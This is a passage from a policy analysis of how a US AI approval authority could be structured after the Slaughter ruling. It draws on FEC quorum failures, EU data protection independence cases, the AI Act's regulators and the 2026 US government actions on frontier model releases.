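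Commissioners disagree about what causes the deadlocks. Lee Goodman, a Republican member, said in 2015 that Congress had set the agency up to gridlock. Another Republican, Caroline Hunter, called the stalemates a function of the bipartisan structure, according to The New York Times' *The Senate confirmed three people to the Federal Election Commission*. The same article reports that Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, and Trevor Potter, a former Republican commissioner, blamed some Republicans' lack of interest in applying the law to candidates of any party.

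Hunter's explanation is incomplete, because the deadlock rate rose tenfold between 2006 and 2016 while the structure stayed the same. A four-vote rule gives each party a veto, but how often the parties use it depends on how much they disagree. An AI approval authority with the same rule might work for years and then deadlock once the parties took opposite sides on AI.

### How the FEC lost its quorum

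On 6 February 2025, Weintraub, then the chair, published a letter from Trump removing her "effective immediately". The letter gave no reason. Her term had ended in 2007, but the law let her stay until a successor took office, and she argued that the President could lawfully replace her only by getting a successor confirmed.

Her removal and a Republican's resignation in January left the FEC with four commissioners, the minimum for a quorum. The commission lost its quorum when Allen Dickerson, a Republican, left on 30 April. Another Republican, Trey Trainor, resigned on 3 October, leaving two Democrats, according to the LobbyComply Blog. If Trump had not fired Weintraub, the FEC would have kept its quorum until Trainor left.

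Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026. Democratic senators asked him for a bipartisan slate, according to *Padilla, Schumer, Colleagues Blast Trump for Nominating Only Republican Commissioners*, from Senator Padilla's office. The news site NOTUS found that over 25 years the Senate had taken a median of 91 days to confirm an FEC nominee. Stow and Woodson waited 293 days just for a committee vote, which they won on party lines on 1 December.

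The full Senate will probably confirm Trump's FEC nominees before Democrats take control in January, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). Former Republican commissioners had urged the Senate to hurry, warning that Democrats could otherwise block the nominees "indefinitely" (Greenwood, 2026, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*).

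The law firm Perkins Coie explains that without a quorum, the FEC cannot open investigations, approve settlements or issue binding advisory opinions. In April 2026 the FEC told a judge that, without a quorum, it also had no authority to argue the merits of a case against it (FEC, 2026). CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reported that the midterm campaign went ahead without a working regulator, in what forecasters expected to be the most expensive election cycle on record.

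By December more than 300 cases were waiting, and nearly a third were close to the five-year deadline for bringing them. Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the subjects of the complaints include the President. Nobody has shown that Trump left the seats empty for this reason, but he had little to lose by doing so.

Congress provided a partial remedy for inaction. If the FEC does not act on a complaint within 120 days, the person who filed it can sue the commission. If the commission then ignores a court order to act, that person can sue the alleged offender directly. This remedy is slow, but it does not depend on anyone the President can fire. An AI statute could include the same remedy for complaints that a developer had released a model without approval.

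If the Senate confirms both nominees, the FEC will have two Republicans and two Democrats. Every action will then need all four votes, and firing one more Democrat would break the quorum again, as the news site IVN points out.

### Other boards that could not act

Trump's firings in early 2025 also left three employment agencies without a quorum.

The National Labor Relations Board needs three members to decide cases, and it had two after President Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox. Apart from short periods when courts reinstated her, it could not decide cases until new members arrived in December 2025. Regional staff still investigated complaints and ran union elections, but employers that lost could appeal to the board, which could not rule on their appeals.

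The Merit Systems Protection Board fell to one member that spring, just as thousands of newly fired federal workers were appealing. Its judges could still issue initial decisions, but the board could not review them until October.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against discrimination at work, lost its quorum when Trump fired two Democrats in January 2025. In this case the loss worked against him, because the Republican he had put in charge needed a vote to withdraw harassment guidance issued under Biden. The commission did not hold that vote until January 2026, after the Senate had confirmed a third member.

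Courts enforce quorum requirements. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that two members of the labor board had lacked the power to decide cases on their own, though they had already decided almost 600.

A quorum requirement is much weaker if the agency can set it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had only two members by October 2026, both Republicans. Days before it shrank to two, it amended its 31-year-old quorum rule so that one commissioner can act when the other is disqualified from a matter, according to *Trump nominates Johnson, Levine to fill SEC’s empty commission seats* (Almazora, 2026). An AI statute would have to set the quorum itself and specify whether staff may keep using delegated powers when there is no quorum. Otherwise three commissioners could delegate approvals to a friendly official just before two of them left.

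### What Congress can still write

In its July 2026 analysis of *Slaughter*, the Congressional Research Service discusses quorum rules, supermajority votes, Senate consent and procedural duties. A statutory quorum gives the Senate some control, because senators can keep an agency below the minimum by refusing to confirm nominees. A supermajority rule lets a minority of commissioners block action.

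Congress could also require Senate consent for inferior officers, such as the head of an AI authority's testing laboratory, but it may then have to give up their removal protection. The 1886 precedent *Perkins* covers officers whom a department head appoints, whereas the President appointed the postmaster in *Myers* with the Senate's consent.

Procedural duties are rules about how an agency must make decisions, such as consulting the public before it issues a regulation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned procedural rules that apply generally. A duty to publish the staff's safety findings before an approval takes effect would bind a single administrator as well as a commission, and it would still apply if officials were fired.

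In The Bulwark's *The Supreme Court Broke Independent Agencies*, Todd Phillips, who has taught administrative law, proposes a quorum rule that is milder than a supermajority vote. The agency could act only if at least one member of each party was in office and not recused. The minority could still lose every vote, but it would see the evidence, argue its case and be able to warn the public. A President could fire the minority members, but the agency would then have to stop acting until the Senate confirmed replacements.

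For an AI authority, this has an advantage over the FEC's rule because two opposition members could not delay a model's approval to gain leverage on another issue. But it would also let three allies of the President approve a dangerous model over the opposition's objections.

### The crypto market bill of 2026

Congress had an early chance to try such a rule. The Clarity Act would have divided oversight of cryptocurrencies between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), giving the CFTC the larger share, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). By then, only one of the CFTC's five seats was filled, by a Republican.

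A Senate draft from November 2025 would have required the CFTC to be "fully constituted" with at least two nominated commissioners, according to Orrick's *Clarity Act Coming Into Focus* (2025). In committee, Democrats wanted a fully staffed, bipartisan commission, and Senator Amy Klobuchar objected to giving broad new authority to an agency with "one Republican member" (DL News). The Democrats' amendment failed 12–11 on party lines, as did others on ethics and illicit finance (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Digital Commodity Intermediaries Act Clears Senate Ag Committee*, 2026).

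Phillips argued in July that senators should insist on a bipartisan quorum, since the bill needed Democratic votes. On 15 September a procedural motion on the bill failed 49–50, short of the 60 votes required, with a handful of Republicans also opposed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Besides objecting to the empty seats, Democrats wanted stricter conflict-of-interest rules because of the Trump family's crypto businesses.

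After the Democrats won the midterms, Trump nominated one Republican and one Democrat to each of the two agencies. Almazora reports that these were his first Democratic nominees to either agency since he returned to office. The timing suggests the coming change of Senate control mattered, though the White House gave no reason in its notice. Even if the Senate confirms the two Democrats, Trump can fire them the next day, and no quorum rule would discourage him from doing so.

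Since the bill failed, both agencies have continued to make crypto policy under their existing powers, without a single Democrat voting. Senators who withhold new powers until a commission is bipartisan have much less leverage if the commission can already do most of what the President wants. They would have more leverage over an AI approval authority that did not exist yet.

### A five-member AI commission

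Suppose Congress creates an AI approval authority with five members, at most three from one party, and requires four votes to approve or refuse a model. The President's party holds three seats. Developers submit twelve models a year, and the staff find ten acceptable and two dangerous. If the President fires both opposition members and nominates no replacements, the three remaining members can neither approve the ten acceptable models nor refuse the two dangerous ones.

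What happens to the twelve models depends on a different clause of the statute.

| Models submitted in a year | No decision means no release | No decision means release |
|---|---|---|
| Ten acceptable models | None released | Ten released |
| Two dangerous models | None released | Two released |

Under the first statute, the firings keep ten useful models off the market. A President who wants to halt AI development might accept that, but one who wants to help the industry will soon hear from angry developers. Opposition senators can then demand genuine opponents in the empty seats before they agree to confirm anyone. Under the second statute, the firings end the review without repealing the law, and an industry-friendly President has no reason to fill the seats.

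The President's three allies cannot approve a donor's model under the first statute or refuse a rival's under the second. They could do both if three votes were enough. The four-vote rule therefore protects well against favouritism in single cases, but poorly against a President who is content for the default to apply to everyone. Such rules can block a decision, but no voting threshold can make the authority test a suspicious model or approve a safe one.

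A short vacancy does less damage. If the President nominated replacements at once and the Senate took 91 days, the median for the FEC, about three of the twelve models would arrive during the vacancy. The first statute would delay their release, and the second would allow them onto the market without review.

For new frontier models, the first default looks better because a delay ends when the Senate fills the seats, while a release can be irreversible. A long deadlock would still do serious harm, and Congress might respond by abolishing the authority. Congress could reduce that harm by letting minor updates go ahead when the authority did not respond in time.

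The first default also has gaps that a drafter would need to close. If suing a developer takes four votes, a company could release its model without permission and an authority without those votes could do nothing, just as the FEC cannot pursue its 300 cases, so somebody else must be able to sue. Withdrawing approval from a model that turns out to be dangerous after it goes on sale would take four votes too. Congress could let two members, or the head of the testing laboratory, suspend an approval for thirty days.

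The party limit also has a loophole, because independents do not count towards it. A President could fill a fourth seat with a loyal independent and would then have the four votes needed to act without the other party. The Senate could refuse to confirm the independent, but a Senate controlled by the President's party might not.

### Whether the courts would allow it

Phillips expects a bipartisan quorum to survive *Slaughter* because it doesn't depend on protecting commissioners from removal. Congress decides how much power an agency has, so it can presumably decide how many votes the agency needs to use that power. The Constitution gives the Senate a say in who fills the seats.

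A challenger would answer that the rule penalizes the President for firing commissioners. Roberts reasoned in *Slaughter* that officers must not use the President's power against the President's wishes. Under a four-vote rule, an opposition commissioner can withhold a vote the President needs, and firing that commissioner does not produce the vote. A court that cared more about presidential control than about removal might find this unacceptable. No majority of the Supreme Court has adopted that view, and ordinary quorums, which treat all members alike, look fairly safe.

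Rules that mention party are more open to constitutional challenge, because they limit whom the President may appoint. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down the FEC's original arrangement, in which congressional leaders chose four of the six voting members. In *Myers*, the Court accepted that Congress may set qualifications for an office, provided they do not narrow the choice so far that Congress is in effect naming the officer. A cap of three seats per party leaves the President millions of candidates, but a court would probably strike down a seat reserved for someone chosen by the opposition's Senate leader.

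The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, challenged the FEC's party limit in court. In 1993, a federal appeals court declined to rule on the limit because nothing showed that the President would have chosen different people without it. The dispute would be much clearer if a President nominated a fourth member of one party.

If the court then struck down only the party limit, the four-vote rule would stay in force but lose most of its purpose. The President could fire the opposition members of an AI approval authority and, with the Senate's consent, fill all five seats with allies.

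## The European Union: independence required by law, and the AI Act's regulators

EU law requires removal protection for the heads of some regulators, although US law now forbids it for most. The best-developed EU rules cover data protection authorities, which check how companies and public bodies use personal data and which every member state must have at least one of. A 1995 directive required these authorities to act "with complete independence" but did not define the phrase, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, took three governments to court over it.

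The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies this standard to only a small part of AI regulation. The AI Office, which oversees frontier models, is part of the European Commission, and its head has no comparable protection.

### What complete independence means

Each German state's government could scrutinise the authority that supervised private companies' use of data, and could influence or replace its decisions. Germany argued that the authorities needed independence only from the companies they supervised.

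The Court of Justice disagreed in *Commission v Germany* (2010). It held that a public body is normally independent when it can act freely, "without taking any instructions or being put under any pressure", and that the word "complete" also ruled out indirect influence. A state government might go easy on a company that mattered to the local economy, or want access to the data for tax or police work. The "mere risk" of such political influence was enough, without proof that it had happened, because officials who expect to be overruled may adjust their decisions in advance, which the judges called "prior compliance".

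Germany also argued, much as Roberts later did in *Slaughter*, that because data protection authorities can give orders to citizens and companies, democracy requires a minister to control them and answer to parliament for what they do. The Court of Justice replied that democracy allows public bodies outside the ordinary chain of command. Parliament or the government can still appoint their leaders, the law can define their powers and make them report to parliament, and courts can review their decisions.

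This is a good answer for a regulator that applies fairly settled rules. It is weaker for an AI approval authority, which would often have to decide how much risk to accept. Neither a yearly report nor court review gives voters much say in that decision.

The Austrian case concerned subtler pressure. Austria's authority had six part-time members, and the law barred anyone from giving them instructions. But the member who ran its daily business was a federal official whose superior in the civil service assessed their work and could affect their promotion. The authority's staff belonged to the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's department, and the Chancellor had a right to information about all the authority's work.

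The Court of Justice ruled in *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012) that freedom from instructions was essential to independence but not sufficient. An official who hopes for promotion may comply in advance, and the authority could hardly seem impartial when it supervised the department that employed its staff. The case suggests a gap in the American debate, which is mostly about dismissal, because a government can still influence an official it cannot fire if that official wants a better job.

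### The Hungarian commissioner

András Jóri began a six-year term as Hungary's data protection commissioner in September 2008. Parliament could remove him early only by a two-thirds vote and on narrow grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a criminal conviction.

In 2011 the government sent citizens questionnaires about the new constitution and about social policy. The forms carried barcodes that could link people's political opinions to their names. Verfassungsblog's *Making Infringement Procedures More Effective* (2014) recounts that Jóri warned the agency responsible and then, in June 2011, ordered it to destroy the data. The agency challenged his order in court.

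While that case was pending, Hungary abolished his post. A new authority with essentially the same tasks opened on 1 January 2012, and Prime Minister Viktor Orbán nominated Attila Péterfalvi to lead it for nine years. Péterfalvi had held the old post from 2001 to 2007, according to NAIH (2015), the new authority's annual report.

Hungary argued that a state may choose what kind of authority it wants, and that replacing the person in charge did not matter as long as the new authority was free to do its work. It also said that Jóri had not wanted the new job. The Court of Justice rejected these arguments in *Commission v Hungary* (2014). It held that governments may redesign an authority but must let the person in office finish the term, because otherwise every commissioner would work under the threat of a reorganisation. The ruling closes a loophole in removal protection, since a legislature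 that cannot fire an official can often abolish the office.

The Court of Justice declared that Hungary had broken EU law and ordered it to pay the legal costs. It did not order Jóri's reinstatement, because in this kind of case the judges only establish the breach, and the state must then work out how to comply. The European Commission's *Court of Justice upholds independence of data protection authorities* (2014), a memo issued the same day, left it to Hungary to say what it would do.

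Jóri never got his post back. His original term would have ended less than six months after the judgment, and Péterfalvi was still the authority's president when it held an anniversary conference, according to a summary by NAIH (2025). To reinstate Jóri, Hungary would have had to remove Péterfalvi before his own term ended, which would have broken the same rule again. By April 2014 Péterfalvi had not enforced the order to destroy the data, and the government was still sending out similar questionnaires, according to Verfassungsblog.

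By contrast, a judge let Lisa Cook stay at the Federal Reserve while she sued. EU judges can also step in before a case is decided. In 2018 Poland forced out many of its supreme court judges by lowering their retirement age, and the Court of Justice ordered it to let them return while the case was pending, which Poland did. But the European Commission brought its case over Jóri five months after he had left, and it asked only for a declaration that Hungary had broken the law.

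The Verfassungsblog article recommended that the EU combine related breaches into one case and withhold money from governments that ignored the result. In 2020 the EU adopted a law that lets it withhold funds, but only where breaches of the rule of law affect its budget or financial interests, so dismissing an AI regulator would rarely qualify.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 directive in 2018, turned much of this case law into explicit rules. Members of an authority serve for at least four years, though states could make some of the first terms shorter to stagger them. A state may dismiss members only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. The authority chooses its own staff.

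### National authorities under the AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) splits enforcement between the member states and the European Commission. National market surveillance authorities check most AI systems, including those the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants.

Under Article 70, these authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The article omits the word "complete", sets no minimum term and does not limit dismissal. A government could argue that the EU's legislators knew how to require complete independence and chose not to. But in the German case, the Court of Justice took the ordinary meaning of independence to exclude instructions and pressure before it considered the word "complete". How much control Article 70 leaves to ministers is therefore uncertain.

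The Act protects regulators' independence most strongly where the government itself uses the AI. For most systems used by police, border agencies and courts, a state must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence.

For everything else, several governments have chosen bodies close to ministers. Spain created a new agency attached to its digital ministry. Italy divided the work in 2025 between its digital agency and its cybersecurity agency, both of which answer to the government. Denmark gave the leading role to a government agency for digital affairs, and Germany planned to use its existing regulator for telecoms and energy networks. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) reports that Hungary decided in 2024 to create a specialised organisation under a minister's supervision. For data protection, the Court of Justice struck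 down supervision by state governments in Germany.

### The AI Office

National authorities have little control over frontier models because the Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission assigns this work to the AI Office, which is legally a function of the Commission rather than a separate agency. The Act also preserves the Commission's freedom to organise its own departments, so the Commission could merge or dissolve the Office without the legal obstacle that Hungary faced in Jóri's case.

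Developers do not need the Office's permission to release a model, but they must notify the Commission when a model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, and then assess and reduce the risks themselves. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

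The EU also has a protected regulator of its own, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how EU institutions handle personal data and supervises their use of AI. The table compares the two.

| | European Data Protection Supervisor | Head of the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The European Parliament and the member states' governments, from a list the Commission draws up | The Commission |
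| Term | Five years, renewable | The AI Act sets none |
| Who can remove | Only the Court of Justice, for serious misconduct or unfitness for the post | The Commission, which can also move the head to another job |
| Who takes the final decision | The Supervisor | The Commission |

The AI Office would clearly fail the standard from the Austrian case if that standard applied to it. Its head is an official whose superiors assess and promote staff, and its employees work for the institution that might want to influence them.

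The Commission has some independence, however. Its 27 members, one from each country, serve five-year terms and may not take instructions from any government. It can decide by majority vote, so a prime minister who wanted leniency for a national AI company would have to persuade commissioners from other countries, and could not dismiss any commissioner. But the terms all end together, and the Commission's president can make any member resign. The design therefore protects AI enforcement from national governments much better than from the Commission's own leadership.

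That leadership has goals besides safety. The commissioner responsible for the AI Office also promotes Europe's technology industry, and the Office helps companies adopt AI. The US Congress separated safety regulation from industry promotion for nuclear power in 1974.

An independent EU agency would be harder to create than a national one. Since its 1958 *Meroni* ruling, the Court of Justice has restricted how much discretion EU institutions can give to outside bodies. It relaxed this restriction in 2014, when it let a financial agency keep its emergency power to ban certain trades because the law set precise conditions for using it. For medicines, a separate agency evaluates each product, but the Commission issues the authorisation. An EU authority for AI could follow the same arrangement, or it could make final decisions itself under detailed criteria for refusing an AI model. Giving the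 authority the final decision would protect it more from the Commission, but would be easier to challenge in court.

### Political pressure and the amendments

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in key parts of the AI Act. A spokesman answered that there would be none. In August, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. In November the Commission proposed delaying most of the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus.

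The stated purpose was to simplify the rules. The law firm Schjødt's newsletter *privacy corner dec 2025* (2025) suggested that American pressure might have contributed, but said that no one was likely ever to know.

All of this pressure was about the rules, not a particular model. But the Commission both enforces the Act and has the main power to propose changes to it, so companies and foreign governments can press the same institution for lenient enforcement and for weaker rules. The FTC, by contrast, cannot introduce a bill to weaken its own statute. A proposed amendment to the Act is public, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments both have to agree to it, whereas the Commission could quietly be lenient towards one developer without their agreement.

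The November proposal also included giving the AI Office sole responsibility for many AI products built on a general-purpose model when the same company developed both. This has practical advantages, since one team of specialists could examine both. It also moves decisions from national authorities, which Article 70 requires to act independently, to an office that the Commission controls directly.

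### Formal independence and party appointments

Legal protection has not always kept politics out of European regulators. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik's *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016) examined about 700 top appointments to more than 100 regulatory agencies in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. It found that the more legally independent an agency was, the more likely its leaders were to have ties to a governing party.

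The likely reason is that a government that cannot give a regulator orders or fire its head has more to gain from appointing an ally to run it. This fits what Devins and Lewis found at American commissions.

The study does not show that independence is useless. Party ties only roughly predict how an official will decide a case, and a protected official can disappoint the politicians who appointed them. Governments may also give the most independence to the most important agencies, where they would care about appointments anyway. Protection matters most when an election brings in a government that did not choose the officials. Jóri was in that position in 2011, and his formal safeguards did not protect him.

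EU law restricts appointments much less than dismissals. The Court of Justice accepted in the German case that a government may choose an authority's leaders, and the GDPR still allows this if the procedure is transparent. The rules for an EU approval authority for AI could be stricter and require the European Parliament and the member states' governments to agree on its leaders, as they must for the Data Protection Supervisor. That would make it harder for one party to appoint an ally, though a disagreement could delay the appointment.

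## How the US government decided on frontier model releases in 2026

Congress had not created an AI approval authority by June 2026, but the government was already influencing which frontier models reached the public. That month, one developer withdrew two models because of an order from the Commerce Secretary, and another delayed a third model at officials' request. The President could remove at will all the officials known to have made the year's main decisions, and could have done so before *Slaughter*.

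| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who decided | Legal power | Reasons published at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February to 4 March | Exclude Anthropic from military supply chains | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, after a post by Trump | Two procurement laws | Social media posts |
| 2 June | Set up voluntary testing before release | Trump | General presidential authority | The order's statement of purpose |
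| 12 June | Require a licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Export control law | None |
| 26 June | Ask OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | Officials nobody has named | None, because OpenAI agreed | None |
| August | Complete the testing framework | White House and security agencies | The 2 June order | None |

### The supply chain designation

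US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Defense Department to put an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept one. He threatened otherwise to label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits, but Anthropic refused the clause.

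In a social media post on 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal letters reached Anthropic on 4 March and cited two laws that let the department keep risky suppliers out of sensitive systems.

Despite this, Anthropic could still release models to the public. But the episode showed other developers that a dispute with the administration could cost them a lot of money, since Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone.

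Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with conflicting results. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them in public and had given it no chance to respond first. The statute also required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and the record did not show which alternatives he had considered. The department's main technical worry had been that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during a military operation, but by August the government no longer disputed that the company could not access the model once the military had installed it.

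On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government. It held that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk under the second law, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less sure what counts as a risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

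### The executive order of 2 June

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. It briefed officials beforehand and at first gave the model only to selected organisations for defensive work. The White House then prepared an order on testing such models before release.

A draft from May would have given the government access for up to 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump called off the signing planned for 21 May because he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

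Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or give anyone a right to sue. The NSA director has no removal protection, and Trump fired a previous director, Timothy Haugh, in April 2025.

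### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. In practice, the company had to switch both models off for everyone.

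Lutnick probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly sent such letters about chip exports to China, but never one this broad. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that applying export law to the mere use of a model raises legal questions. The dispute ended before any court answered them.

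The government did not publish the letter or explain it. Anthropic said officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards. It considered these bypasses minor and common to other companies' models. Within days, a large group of cybersecurity experts objected that the order was hurting defenders without a compelling reason.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement altogether. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not clear what had persuaded officials to do so. Without published reasons, other developers could not learn from the episode how to avoid the same order.

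OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Instead it gave the model to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, quotes the company as saying that officials had requested this. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI received no formal order that it could have challenged in court.

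### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

The framework was secret, but on 5 August Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that it would exempt cheaper models that anyone can download. The exemption would spare smaller developers a burden, but it would be hard to undo if it proved too generous. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy helps large companies, because officials showed them the framework but largely left out open-source developers.

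Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the records. In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Around the start of November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had since refused to produce key documents. A developer can therefore be asked to follow rules that the public and most of its competitors cannot read.

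### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to a licensing system, because the administration sets the standards, helps decide who gets early access and tells companies when they may release a model. In its view, a developer that has watched the government act against Anthropic cannot treat a request as voluntary. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) similarly describes the framework as voluntary in form but with mandatory implications.

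The think tank worries mainly about favouritism. In its example, officials choose the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. A President could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which his family had invested release its own. Because the rules are secret, outsiders might never find out.

In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, law professor Wilf-Townsend (2026) similarly objects that officials acted alone, without published standards, and seem to have concentrated on one company even though its competitors may have had similar models. If a few giant developers come to dominate the industry, he expects them to have strong incentives to trade favours with politicians. An administration that is now harsh with Anthropic could later be unusually generous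 to it or to a rival.

In June, two developers waited for officials' agreement before offering their models widely, which supports the comparison with licensing. It is less clear whether the framework has worked like licensing since August.

The evidence of favouritism is weaker. The order against Anthropic came less than four months after Trump had publicly attacked the company, which makes suspicion reasonable. But officials also delayed OpenAI, its main rival, and nobody has shown that they intended to help a competitor. OpenAI did get easier treatment, because it could plan a limited launch while Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using.

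### The government's case

Trump's order presents the testing as a way to handle new security risks while avoiding "overly burdensome regulation". A model that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them. Early access gives defenders a head start, and the order specifically mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, notes that rogue AI agents had breached companies only weeks before the framework was ready.

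Critics accept part of this. Wilf-Townsend sees clear reasons to worry about releasing hacking tools widely and thinks the executive branch must keep a role in national security reviews. The Center for American Progress says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Speed is a good argument for letting one official act first. Lutnick's order came three days after the launch, while an agency usually needs months to write a rule. There is also a case for keeping the tests themselves classified, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses to look for.

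Neither argument justifies this much secrecy. Lutnick could have published a short explanation during the 18 days his order was in force, and the White House could say who decides, by when and on what general criteria without revealing any of the tests.

The government's position on military purchases is stronger. Hegseth argued that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations, and Lin agreed that the department may choose its AI vendor. In April, the Washington appeals court was also reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. But the department could have switched vendors without Hegseth forbidding contractors from working with Anthropic on unrelated business. Officials also weakened their case by discussing cooperation on Mythos with the company they had called a security threat.

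### What a different structure could have changed

A commission would have made almost no difference to the supply chain designation. Even if Congress had created an AI approval authority, the Defense Secretary would still have controlled what the military buys. The Constitution and procurement laws were the relevant limits on that power, and judges disagreed about whether Hegseth had violated them.

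Two existing commissions also acted on Trump's post. The next day, the NRC refused a request to use Claude, calling its use "strictly prohibited", and the Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to remove it the following Monday. Both acted four months before *Slaughter*, though Trump had already fired one NRC member. Their response is weak evidence of how commissioners would treat a licence, because choosing office software is a much smaller matter. Still, it suggests a President can direct a commission's routine business without firing anyone.

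The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was much closer to an approval decision. If a five-member authority had approved both models on 9 June, Lutnick could still have sent his letter on 12 June, because his export powers do not depend on another agency's opinion. The public could have compared his claims with the authority's published findings, but those findings would not have put the models back on sale.

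Congress could change that by limiting export controls on models the authority had approved. If the authority alone had been able to suspend such a model, Lutnick would have had to persuade three commissioners. That limit would also make a real emergency harder to handle, unless the statute allowed a short suspension without a vote.

Fixed terms would hardly have mattered in a dispute that lasted 18 days. Removal protection would hardly have mattered either, since there is no public sign that Lutnick resisted the President. Removal protection could have mattered on the imagined commission if three members had voted to keep the models available and Trump had wanted the opposite, but since *Slaughter* he could have fired them.

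A commission structure could have made the most difference to the framework. A 1976 federal law generally requires commissions to meet in public, except when they discuss classified matters. Members from the other party could also have read the classified parts and warned Congress if the criteria favoured particular companies. An agency run by a single administrator would have neither safeguard, although Congress could require either kind of agency to publish its general criteria.

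No regulator's structure can stop a developer from agreeing to an informal request, as OpenAI did. If an authority had been legally required to decide by a deadline and give reasons, OpenAI could at least have asked it for an official decision. OpenAI might still have preferred to wait twelve days rather than quarrel with a President who controls government contracts and export licences.

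## Proposals for a US AI approval authority after the ruling

Under *Slaughter*, a body that grants or refuses permission to private developers exercises executive power, so the President must be able to dismiss its heads at will. A body that only tests models and reports the results might still have leaders who are protected from at-will removal. Designers of a federal AI regulator therefore have to choose between giving it the power to block a release and giving its leaders that protection.

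### Testing without the power to block

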